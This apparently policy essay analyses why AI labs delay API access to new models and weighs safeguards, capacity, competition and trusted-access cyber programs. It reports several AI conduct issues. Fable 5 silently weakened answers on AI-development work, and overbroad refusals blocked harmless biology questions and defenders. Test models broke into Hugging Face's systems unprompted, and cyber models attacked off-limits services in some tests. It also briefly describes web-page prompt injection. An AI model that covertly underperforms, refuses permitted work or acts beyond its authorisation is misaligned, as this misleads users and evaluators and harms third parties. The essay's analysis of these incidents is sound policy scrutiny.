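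A short delay can harm customers if they do not know it will be short. On launch day, The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* called the missing API access "a meaningful delay" for enterprise customers who build on it. OpenAI had told them only that access would come "very soon", and when it had said "soon" in February, the wait was 19 days.

### Delaying access or withdrawing it

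Suppose a company builds a customer service agent on GPT-5.5. It spends weeks adjusting its prompts, tests the agent on old complaints and signs contracts that promise a certain quality of service. If OpenAI then withdraws the model, the agent may fail for thousands of people. If OpenAI had instead delayed API access, the company would have kept using GPT-5.4 for a while longer. A delay does less harm and is easier to plan around, at least for customers who already have a working product.

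OpenAI, for example, has deprecated an API version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized model for approved customers. In November 2026 it was telling the remaining customers to move to a newer model before it removes the old one on 1 February 2027. This was an ordinary retirement, not an emergency withdrawal for safety reasons. Chat users also get notice. When GPT-5.5 launched, OpenAI planned to keep GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT for about another six weeks, until 5 June. Chat users therefore depend on particular models too, though a person can usually switch models more easily than a business can rebuild its software.

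Even a small withdrawal of access causes trouble. For example, after OpenAI corrected a technical problem in the identity checks for its trusted access program, it removed access from the affected accounts. It apologized and asked people to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. These were individuals in a special program, so the case is only indirect evidence about businesses that run products on the API.

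The case for waiting is weaker if OpenAI can effectively cut off API users after release. It withdraws access routinely, and its rules provide for temporary suspensions, blocked end users and bans. In 2020, OpenAI gave this power as one reason for offering GPT-3 through an API.

The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes cutting off a customer from withdrawing a model. OpenAI can easily cut off one suspicious customer at any time. Withdrawing a model from everyone is disruptive, but it could become necessary if somebody published a jailbreak that worked for any user and OpenAI could not quickly fix it. The argument for delay depends only on the possibility of this second, rarer case.

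Yet instead of delaying a model or withdrawing it, OpenAI can release it with strict limits and loosen them later. Before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Altman said OpenAI planned to begin with product restrictions to stop people from using its coding models for cybercrime, according to The Decoder. The company has since done much the same in the API. The cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and OpenAI described this as a conservative start that it would adjust with experience. At launch, Astra refused to write even a proof-of-concept exploit, and OpenAI planned to relax its safeguards for approved defenders in the following weeks.

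Loosening a filter disrupts nobody's product, so this approach also avoids withdrawing something that businesses depend on. It requires a filter that already works in the API, so a company without one would still have a reason to wait. Strict limits also block some legitimate security work, as OpenAI acknowledged with Astra. But they affect security professionals most, while an API delay affects every developer, including those whose products have nothing to do with security.

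## The case that capacity and competition explain the delay

A sceptic can accept that an API needs its own safeguards but doubt that they determine when developers get a model. While a new model is available only in ChatGPT or Codex, people who want it have to subscribe, OpenAI can cap how much they use it, and rival products have to use an older model. Without commercial pressure to release the API version, safety work that would otherwise take a week may take a month.

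### What a company gains by waiting

Computing power is scarce. In April 2026 the analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that the main cost of serving one customer is losing the chance to serve another with the same chips. He used Microsoft as an example. Its cloud business missed investors' growth expectations because the company gave new chips first to its own products, such as Copilot, and to its researchers. Microsoft's finance chief said cloud growth would have passed 40% if the cloud business had received all the chips that came online over two quarters. The company's own products had higher margins and earned more from each customer over time.

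OpenAI has to make a similar choice between subscribers and API customers. It admitted to shortages when it put developers on a waitlist for GPT-4 and when it limited GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark to Pro subscribers. In June 2026 Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, predicted in his newsletter Interconnects that the leading labs would start delaying API access to their best models to save computing power, prevent copying and concentrate on higher-margin uses. Lambert thinks people who depend on coding agents will always pay more for the best one, and says he would pay $2,000 a month for today's tools.

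Model makers also increasingly compete with their own API customers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that ran largely on Anthropic's models. Anthropic then released Claude Code, competing directly with one of its best customers. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot now have roughly equal shares of the market, together more than 70%. In a market that close, a few weeks' head start with a better model could win a lot of customers. *Up the Stack* gives a longer-term reason to favor one's own products: competition will probably push the price of running models down towards cost, leaving little lasting profit in selling access to them.

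Alex Kantrowitz took the argument furthest in July 2026, in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. He reasoned that a lab far ahead of its competitors should sell its model at a large markup, while evenly matched labs will make their money from products. He saw OpenAI and Anthropic as having a narrow lead, and argued that a lab in that position may do best to keep its newest model to itself and build products that competitors can't match with older technology.

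### Commercial reasons to open the API early

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea of keeping the best models from the public. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview that Big Technology quoted, calling concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". Kantrowitz thought that hoarding was unlikely and would probably destroy the labs' API revenue just as they were preparing to go public. But Altman was rejecting permanent hoarding, and his answer doesn't rule out a delay of a few weeks, which would cost the labs much less revenue.

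A shortage of computing power does not clearly explain why subscribers get a model first. API customers pay for every token, while subscribers pay a flat fee and may use up their whole allowance. Stratechery argued that Anthropic, which released Mythos only to a limited group of companies, was already short of computing power, and that offering the model on flat-rate plans would have made the shortage much worse. By that reasoning, a company short of chips should open the API first, at a high price, and make its subscribers wait. The capacity explanation therefore needs another assumption, such as that capped subscriptions are easier to plan for, or that losing subscribers to a rival costs more than losing developers.

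When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, selected organizations got it before either ChatGPT or API users, which does not fit a policy of putting subscribers first. Infobae's *Sam Altman se disculpó por el lanzamiento “caótico” de GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no firm date for wider access, and that Pro subscribers, who usually get new products early, were especially annoyed. OpenAI promised paying users an extra reset of their usage limits for each day they went without Astra, so each day of delay committed it to providing more usage of its own products.

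Lambert's forecast was also about the next five to ten years. So far, OpenAI's delays have become shorter.

### Partners and rivals

OpenAI has treated two makers of rival coding tools very differently. It gave GitHub, which Microsoft owns, early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, even though GitHub's Copilot competes with Codex. Cursor is losing access to OpenAI models altogether.

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, that it would end Cursor's contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of the startup behind Cursor that month. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It also said it relies on custom contracts with large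 partners, partly to provide "safety at scale". OpenAI called the decision "incredibly tough" and gave Cursor the longest notice its contract provided.

The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal makes model access "a competitive instrument" and strengthens Codex. Cursor loses its contractual right to future models such as Astra, but developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys.

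That exception fits either motive. It makes Cursor less convenient than Codex while OpenAI keeps selling tokens to Cursor's users. But it also gives OpenAI a separate account for each developer, which it can monitor and suspend, instead of one key for everybody. Cursor's case is only indirect evidence about API delays because it is a withdrawal. It does show that OpenAI considers who owns a customer, not just what the customer's users might do with a model.

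### Deep research and the corrected system card

OpenAI's longest recent delay in releasing a model through the API was for deep research. The model's system card, as first published in February 2025, linked its absence from the API to OpenAI's work on persuasion, the risk that people will use a model to change others' beliefs or behavior. OpenAI then said that this wording was wrong and that its persuasion research was separate from its plans for the API.

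The corrected version, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), does not mention the API in its section on persuasion. It still says that OpenAI is reconsidering how it assesses the risk. It also explains that deep research would be a poor tool for mass persuasion because it is a "high-compute, high-latency model with low rate limits", and someone running a campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

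The high cost and slow answers in that explanation would carry over to an API, but OpenAI had set the low limits for ChatGPT. On the date of the card, Plus subscribers got 10 queries a month for $20 and Pro subscribers got 120 for $200 (Willison, 2025). An API normally lets customers buy far more. So even the corrected card gives a reason to think persuasion would be a somewhat bigger problem in the API, although OpenAI denied that this was why it had kept the model out.

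The test results make persuasion a weak reason for singling out this model. OpenAI ran three tests:

- In ChangeMyView, people graded replies to opinions posted on Reddit. Deep research was more persuasive than roughly 80–90% of human replies, and so were the other models tested.
- In MakeMePay, the model played a con artist trying to get money out of GPT-4o. It succeeded in 36% of conversations.
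- In MakeMeSay, the model had to trick GPT-4o into using a codeword. It won 24% of the time, against 62% for o3-mini, a smaller model that developers could already use through the API.

OpenAI rated deep research Medium for persuasion, and its policy at the time allowed it to deploy models rated Medium or below. But the tests measured how well the model argued or manipulated, and OpenAI wrote that real influence also depends on personalizing content, distributing it at scale and presenting it to people over time. An API would make it easier to do all three.

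Other safety concerns may have contributed to the delay. Deep research reads web pages, which may contain hidden instructions, so OpenAI stopped it from constructing its own web addresses because those addresses could be used to send a user's private data to an attacker. The API version could also connect to outside tools and data through a standard called MCP. OpenAI may have needed time to make those connections safe, though it did not give this as a reason for the delay.

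In April, before the API opened in June, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework covers. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue, or handle it through its usage rules. On 24 April, ChatGPT also began using a cheaper version of deep research based on o4-mini. Plus subscribers who had used up their 10 full queries now got 15 more on the lighter model, according to users in the OpenAI forum thread *Does OpenAI API support the Deep Research model?*

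Developers received both versions in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* described the features, prices and webhooks, which notify a developer's software when a long task finishes. It reported no new safeguard and no explanation for the wait.

### Muse Spark

Meta's delay was shorter than OpenAI's for deep research, but outsiders know more about its causes. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first closed model, in its own products. Fortune (2026) warned that few people would be able to use it anywhere else. This limit mattered more than usual because Meta had admitted using specialized, unreleased versions of Llama 4, its previous model, to raise that model's benchmark scores.

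Meta had planned to open an API at about the same time, according to *Meta keeps delaying the release of its new AI model to developers*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Mint. People familiar with the matter said Meta first postponed it to May because testing had revealed bugs and the company needed to build more infrastructure. Meta then postponed it to June. None of the reported reasons concerned misuse.

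Meta missed the June date as well, despite the spokesman's promise. It opened the API on 9 July, about three months after the launch, as a public preview for developers in the United States. The preview offered an updated model, Muse Spark 1.1, which Axios' *Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version* (2026) described as better at coding and longer tasks. The model cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Mark Zuckerberg said was roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models (Quartz, 2026).

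Some companies did not have to wait, because Meta was already testing the API privately with partners when it launched Muse Spark (The Star, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.1 with preview open to developers*, 2026). When Meta announced the public preview, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) quoted the heads of the coding-tool makers Replit and Cline praising the model. Cline's chief executive said the company had wanted early access for its developers.

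The simplest explanation for Meta's delay is that its API was not finished. Meta had never charged businesses for access to a model before, so it had to build a service that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. The delay had no obvious benefit for Meta. It was planning up to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, and its shares had fallen more than 5% in after-hours trading after it raised its spending plans. Zuckerberg said companies asked Meta for an API every week.

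Muse Spark therefore supports only half of the sceptical view. A long API delay can have nothing to do with safeguards, but it can also happen when a company wants to sell access to developers and isn't ready to do so.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Labs do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it without permission by sending the stronger model a very large number of questions. Stratechery quoted Anthropic as accusing three Chinese labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

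Security is one reason to prevent competitors from copying a model. The copy runs outside the original company's control, without its monitors or account bans, and may lack the original model's trained refusals. A lab that withholds dangerous capabilities from most users has reason to worry about a competitor extracting them.

Restricting API access to prevent distillation also protects a lab's prices. Thompson thinks distillation is a real problem for the labs, but says everyone else has an interest in pretending it isn't, because most businesses benefit from cheap open models. Stopping distillation would also make the labs' rivals less useful to customers, which would reduce competition for chips. A lab that cites only security for such a restriction is leaving out a large part of its motive.

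How well an API delay prevents copying depends on the usage caps in the chat product. Anthropic's figures work out to roughly 670 exchanges per account, which is low for an API customer and which an ordinary subscriber to many chat products could easily reach. Deep research had much tighter limits, so collecting 100,000 of its reports in one month would have taken more than 800 Pro accounts and cost about $167,000. Keeping it out of the API would have made copying slow and expensive, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

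A competitor can start copying a model through distillation on the day the API opens, so a one-day delay like GPT-5.5's achieves almost nothing, while a delay of several months could preserve a useful lead. OpenAI did not list distillation among the reasons for its delays in 2025 and 2026. Meta now also offers a model called Muse Spark Open for download, which fits poorly with a fear of copying.

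### What each explanation predicts

Companies rarely publish their reasons in full, but the explanations predict different patterns of release.

| What to look for | If safeguards cause the delay | If capacity causes it | If competition causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the API opens | When new safeguards are ready, which the company can then describe | When the company adds chips or makes the model cheaper to run | When its own product has won customers or rivals have caught up |
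| Who gets in early | Customers it has vetted, even if they are rivals | Customers who pay the most for the computing they use | Partners before rivals |
| Which models wait | The riskiest | The most expensive to run | The ones behind products the company sells |

Deep research fits the capacity explanation best. It was expensive to run, and OpenAI opened the API two months after releasing a cheaper version, announcing no new safeguards. OpenAI rated it Medium in all four of the risk categories it then tracked, yet developers waited far longer for it than for later models rated High or Critical. If risk were the main cause of OpenAI's delays, developers should have waited longer for the models with higher ratings.

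However, the timing of the June API release would also fit a delay caused by concerns about persuasion, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in the same month that the cheaper version appeared. OpenAI's correction counts against that explanation but did not include the real reason for the delay. Competition could also explain it, because deep research helped sell $200 subscriptions. If capacity was the problem, OpenAI could have opened the API in February at a price high enough to limit demand.

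Muse Spark doesn't fit any of the columns well. "More infrastructure" could mean chips, which would support the capacity explanation, or it could mean the software that handles keys, billing and requests. Zuckerberg had described a cloud business as a way to earn money from any excess capacity, which suggests that Meta's own products came first. Meta gave Replit and Cline early access, which is evidence against the idea that it wanted to keep the model from other companies' tools, particularly as it now has its own coding product, Muse Code. Muse Spark can't be used to test whether riskier models wait longer, because it is Meta's first closed model and there is no earlier one to compare it with.

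OpenAI's record on early access is also ambiguous. GitHub competes with OpenAI in coding tools, but its owner, Microsoft, is a close partner of OpenAI and easy to vet, so all three explanations predict that GitHub would get a model early. A small, well-vetted competitor with no ties to OpenAI would be a better test. If it had to wait while less carefully vetted partners got access, safeguards would be a poor explanation for the delay.

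Both motives can also contribute to the same delay. OpenAI may have needed 19 days to prepare the API for GPT-5.3-Codex and still have felt no hurry, because Codex was gaining subscribers in the meantime. To tell which motive set the date, outsiders would need to know when the safeguards passed their final tests. Safety work probably set it if the API opened the next day, but not if it opened three weeks later.

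## The case for restricting users and capabilities instead of the channel

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex without general API access and began sorting users by who they were and what they wanted to do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrated the need for this with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request might come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or from a thief who has stolen the code and wants to exploit them. It is equally ambiguous in ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

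In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) concluded that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the signs that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. If that is right, an API delay is poorly targeted, because it keeps out a developer building appointment software for a clinic but lets in an attacker with a Codex subscription.

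A company that accepts this argument can release a model through every channel at once and restrict what users can do with it. It blocks the dangerous capabilities for everyone, then unlocks them for verified users. Anthropic relied mainly on blocking when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, while OpenAI has built a more elaborate system for unlocking capabilities.

### Blocking for everyone: Claude Fable 5

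When Anthropic gave a few organizations its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company released a public version less than three months later. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Everyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards because, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, people could otherwise use its skills in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5 and released it only to selected partners.

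Developers and chat subscribers both got access to Fable 5 on launch day, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic could send requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that testing had found no universal jailbreaks. It followed the same plan with Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists all three as generally available in its own apps, on its developer platform and through three cloud companies.

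Fable 5 is therefore good evidence that a company can block capabilities instead of delaying the API. But the blocks also stopped a lot of harmless work, and they fell unevenly, so the 5% average understates their effect on some users. Mint carried Wall Street Journal reporting that Fable 5 had refused one user's request to "tell me about mitochondria". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, could not get an answer even to "hello", and suspected the biology in his chat history was the cause. Anthropic said it had needed to be overly conservative at first and had blocked most biology queries. It promised to reduce unnecessary blocks and to offer biologists a version without these safeguards.

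When users asked for help with advanced AI development, Anthropic instead made Fable 5's answers less useful without telling them, and disclosed this only in the system card. It was concerned that developers might use the model to build AI tools without comparable safeguards. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton University, said the guardrail had met with "uniform disdain" and that much of the anger was justified. Other researchers complained that the guardrail would make the model harder to evaluate.

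The complaint about evaluation is strong. Suppose Fable 5 fails thirty of the fifty machine-learning tasks a researcher gives it. The researcher can't tell whether the tasks were too hard or whether Anthropic had weakened the answers, so the result may understate what the model can do. Visible refusals, by contrast, can be counted and reported separately. An API delay postpones the measurement but leaves it accurate.

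Some critics also accused Anthropic of trying to hold back competitors. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a lab worried about AI improving itself should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. His proposal would not address the risk that others build models without safeguards. But, as he points out, Anthropic's restriction applied to outsiders' research and not to its own, so blocking a capability can serve a lab's commercial interests as much as delaying an API can.

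Anthropic defended the restriction, then reversed part of it the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, warning that users might see more false alarms as the company adjusted its filters. Flagged requests about AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Testers can now see when they are no longer testing Fable 5, but they still can't measure how well it performs the blocked tasks.

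### Unlocking for verified users: Trusted Access for Cyber

Blocks on cybersecurity tasks are especially awkward for defenders, whose work often looks like an attack. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The flaw may be unreachable or depend on a rare configuration. Defenders also need a working exploit to check that a patch has fixed the flaw.

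OpenAI created Trusted Access for Cyber to give such people access. The February pilot offered automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organizations. In April, OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model that could analyze compiled software without the source code.

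OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared responses to the same request at three levels of access. A user asked for a working exploit for a published vulnerability in React. With ordinary access, either OpenAI's software flagged the chat or the model offered a harmless alternative, such as a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. But when the user asked it to run the exploit on a live web address, it offered only to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, built the tool for attacking the live address.

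That last request did not establish that the user had permission to attack the address. OpenAI was relying instead on its earlier checks of the user and on monitoring.

In August OpenAI split the program, by then part of a larger effort called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red. The table gives the rules as of late November 2026, from OpenAI's program overview.

| Access | Who can get it | What it unlocks | Main limits |
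|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | General models for code review, patching and planning defenses | Standard safeguards, no specialized cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for work such as malware analysis | Standard safeguards on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on those newer models too, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, for exploit development and penetration testing | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

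Individuals who apply for Blue must be adults with a paid plan, pass the identity check and add a security key. OpenAI may still reject them, because it also considers the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A customer's contract does not guarantee approval.

Under the May rules, OpenAI's safeguards continued to block, even for approved members, credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on third parties' systems and techniques for staying hidden inside a hacked network. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

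For advanced work, almost all of the added access comes with Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported an internal test of requests such as exploit chains and login bypasses. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue approval would therefore have been close to useless for a penetration tester. OpenAI chose these requests because they were sensitive, so the test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with routine defense.

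Blue members have also had to wait for the newest models. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, Blue still did not reduce refusals on the original Astra, which had reached the API 75 days earlier. The longest API delay that OpenAI attributed to safety was 27 days. In a sense, OpenAI has moved the delay from the channel to the access tier. This affects far fewer people, but they are the ones the program is meant to help, and they wait longer.

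### Selected organizations before the public

Anthropic was much more selective with Mythos Preview than OpenAI was with GPT-5.4-Cyber. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reported that 11 organizations had access to Mythos, which it described as the more powerful model. According to ITPro, they included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. The organizations got access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partnership with cyber defenders, and could upgrade to Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic also planned to give access to approved biology researchers and the US government, and to follow with a broader trusted access program.

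In releases like these, API customers can get a model before chat users do. Forrester's price comparison implies that Anthropic sold Mythos Preview by the token, as companies do in an API, months before chat subscribers got Fable 5. A clearer example is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity but still offered first to selected Daybreak Red customers through the API and Codex, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

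A company can control API access tightly if it knows who is using the API. A customer that uses GPT-6 Cyber through the API must send its requests from a project OpenAI has approved and from network addresses on an agreed list, and it must not build the model into products for its own customers. These rules largely remove OpenAI's worry about end users it cannot see, because nobody outside the approved organization should be using the model.

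OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Cyber show why it might want defenders to have a head start. Its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classified as high severity. They also used it to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same testing system had produced 166, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). An attacker with GPT-6 Cyber could have done a great deal of damage before anyone wrote the patches. These results support keeping such a model from the public at first, but because OpenAI's own staff did the work, they don't show how many outside defenders should have it.

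When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it restricted the model's cyber capabilities for most users and unlocked them for a few. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI gave the full capabilities to a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies in its trusted access program. Everyone else would get a stricter version. In one cybersecurity evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chat users had to wait along with developers, so the API's particular risks don't explain the staged release.

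Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told Axios that these capabilities could make attackers more effective without appropriate safeguards. By late November, Daybreak Blue still did not have the looser limits that OpenAI had planned for approved defenders.

### When the government chooses

In summer 2026 the US government began to influence which customers got new models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the order told federal agencies to set up a process for developers to voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The order also ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. Agencies had until 1 August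 to design the process and a classified test to determine which models it would cover.

The government intervened twice before that deadline. Within days of Fable 5's launch, it issued an export control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* reported. The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone in response. Anthropic probably had no quick way to check the nationality of every subscriber, let alone of everyone using a product built on its API. A restriction on some users can therefore cut off all of them if the company can't identify who is restricted.

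About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the decision. According to Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, they argued that the ban disarmed defenders while a new model from China's Zhipu AI filled the gap. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those that other public models already posed. Officials may have had classified evidence that Stamos had not seen. The models had been offline for two weeks by 26 June, and Anthropic later restored them.

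On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, at the government's request. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, reported that the administration had approved these customers. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, said only that OpenAI had shared the partners' details with the authorities. OpenAI did not name the partners, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had turned anyone down.

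OpenAI also gave its own reason for going slowly. It had judged Sol to be below its Critical threshold, but thought combining the model with other tools could create unforeseen risks. Even so, it objected to making the process permanent, because that would keep new models from developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

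OpenAI also chooses its customers. In April it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria and more automation. By November, applicants needed two separate approvals to use its most capable cyber model, based partly on OpenAI's view of how useful they would be.

Altman's objection still has some force, because a defender whom OpenAI rejects can apply to Anthropic, whereas a government can shut that person out of every American lab at once. But a company that picks its own customers may favor profitable ones or keep out rivals, and officials have less reason to do that. An outside appeals body would help with both problems if it could overrule the company's or agency's decision.

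### Who gets left out

Small firms can find verification hard to fit around their work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer says Anthropic's Claude Code found a security flaw in their product that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. To get an exemption from the safeguards, the engineer would have had to show an identity document, give up any data retention exemption and wait several business days, with no guarantee of approval. This is one angry account, but the complaint about timing applies to anyone under attack.

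In the autumn, hackers stole the keys that OpenCode, an open coding platform, used for several AI companies' services and attacked the platform continuously for two days, according to its co-founder Dax Raad. The leading models helped with the investigation at first, then began to refuse when the defenders uploaded suspicious code. OpenCode had to get special access to OpenAI's program before it could continue. If approval takes several business days, it may arrive after the attack is over, so defenders need to apply before an emergency.

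Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had a similar experience in July, after models that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems without being told to. Its responders tried Anthropic's models, which refused to help, and then turned to an open Chinese model. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, thought Daybreak Blue closed this gap. It may for OpenAI's older models, but Blue members face standard safeguards on the newest ones, and OpenAI's approval doesn't change what Anthropic's models refuse.

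Daybreak Red is closed to individual applicants, which excludes freelance vulnerability researchers unless OpenAI makes an exception. A small company that sells security software also cannot build Daybreak access into its product through the ordinary program. OpenAI has tried to reach such companies' customers through its Daybreak Cyber Partners, security firms that use the restricted models for their clients. A hospital that can hire one of those firms benefits, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project still has to rely on Blue or on free help.

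Foreign researchers have less certain access than Americans. The June directive excluded them by nationality, whatever their record, and a lab that sells to customers abroad can't promise this won't happen again. Some security professionals are already moving to models they can run themselves. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, said refusals push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models such as the GLM family. Confidentiality is another reason to run a model locally, since an undisclosed vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars.

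These programs don't suit independent testers well. OpenAI approves people who want to secure particular systems, while a tester may want to find out how dangerous the model itself is. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, most outsiders could test the safeguards but not the capabilities behind them. A company could add a tier for evaluators, but it would then be choosing who may check its work.

### Whether vetting catches misuse

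An identity check discourages people who fear getting caught, but it is little help in predicting what applicants will do once approved. OpenAI therefore adds legal attestations and continued monitoring. In its announcements of the program from February to August, OpenAI did not report how many applicants it had rejected or how many members it had removed for misuse, so it is hard to judge how well the vetting works.

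Vetting also doesn't help if someone steals an approved customer's access. The thieves who took OpenCode's keys would have been much more dangerous with a key that gave access to GPT-6 Cyber. Physical security keys and lists of permitted network addresses are sensible defenses. Restricting users makes these defenses easier to require, since they would apply to a few hundred organizations rather than everyone who uses an API.

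The checks can hinder legitimate users without stopping criminals, who can avoid applying for access altogether. Verified professionals complain that the same request to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from security researchers that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This complaint is strongest where open models are nearly as good as the restricted ones, but GPT-6 Cyber's lead over OpenAI's own earlier models suggests that access to the best model can still matter a lot.

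Vetting users also cannot stop a model from going beyond what an honest user asked for. OpenAI tested this risk by placing an off-limits service within reach of its cyber models. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber left the service alone in 94.49% of tests, and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93%. At those rates, a fully vetted security team that ran 1,000 such jobs could have attacked something it had no permission to touch about 55 times with the earlier model and about once with the newer one. Whether the team uses chat or the API, OpenAI has to handle those cases through monitoring and limits on what an agent can reach.

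## The case that a released model should be open to testing

When OpenAI sells a new model to ChatGPT subscribers, it has judged the model safe enough for a very large number of people to use. Supporters of open testing think outside researchers should then be able to measure its behavior in bulk and without an invitation. During an API delay, researchers mostly can't do this, even though subscribers are already encountering failures that the researchers might have counted.

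This view depends on the claims that a chat product is a poor tool for testing and that the specialists a company invites before release cannot stand in for everyone else. The second claim is harder to establish.

### What a tester needs

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 answers to a certain kind of medical question. If the answers are independent, the chance that a tester who asks n questions never sees the failure is 0.999^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, 0.999^n has to fall to 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 questions. If it takes two minutes to paste each question into a chat window, wait and save the answer, the work takes 100 hours. A program sending 200 requests a minute, the default API limit for GPT-4 in 2023, could collect the answers in 15 minutes. Somebody still has to grade them, though another model can do much of that.

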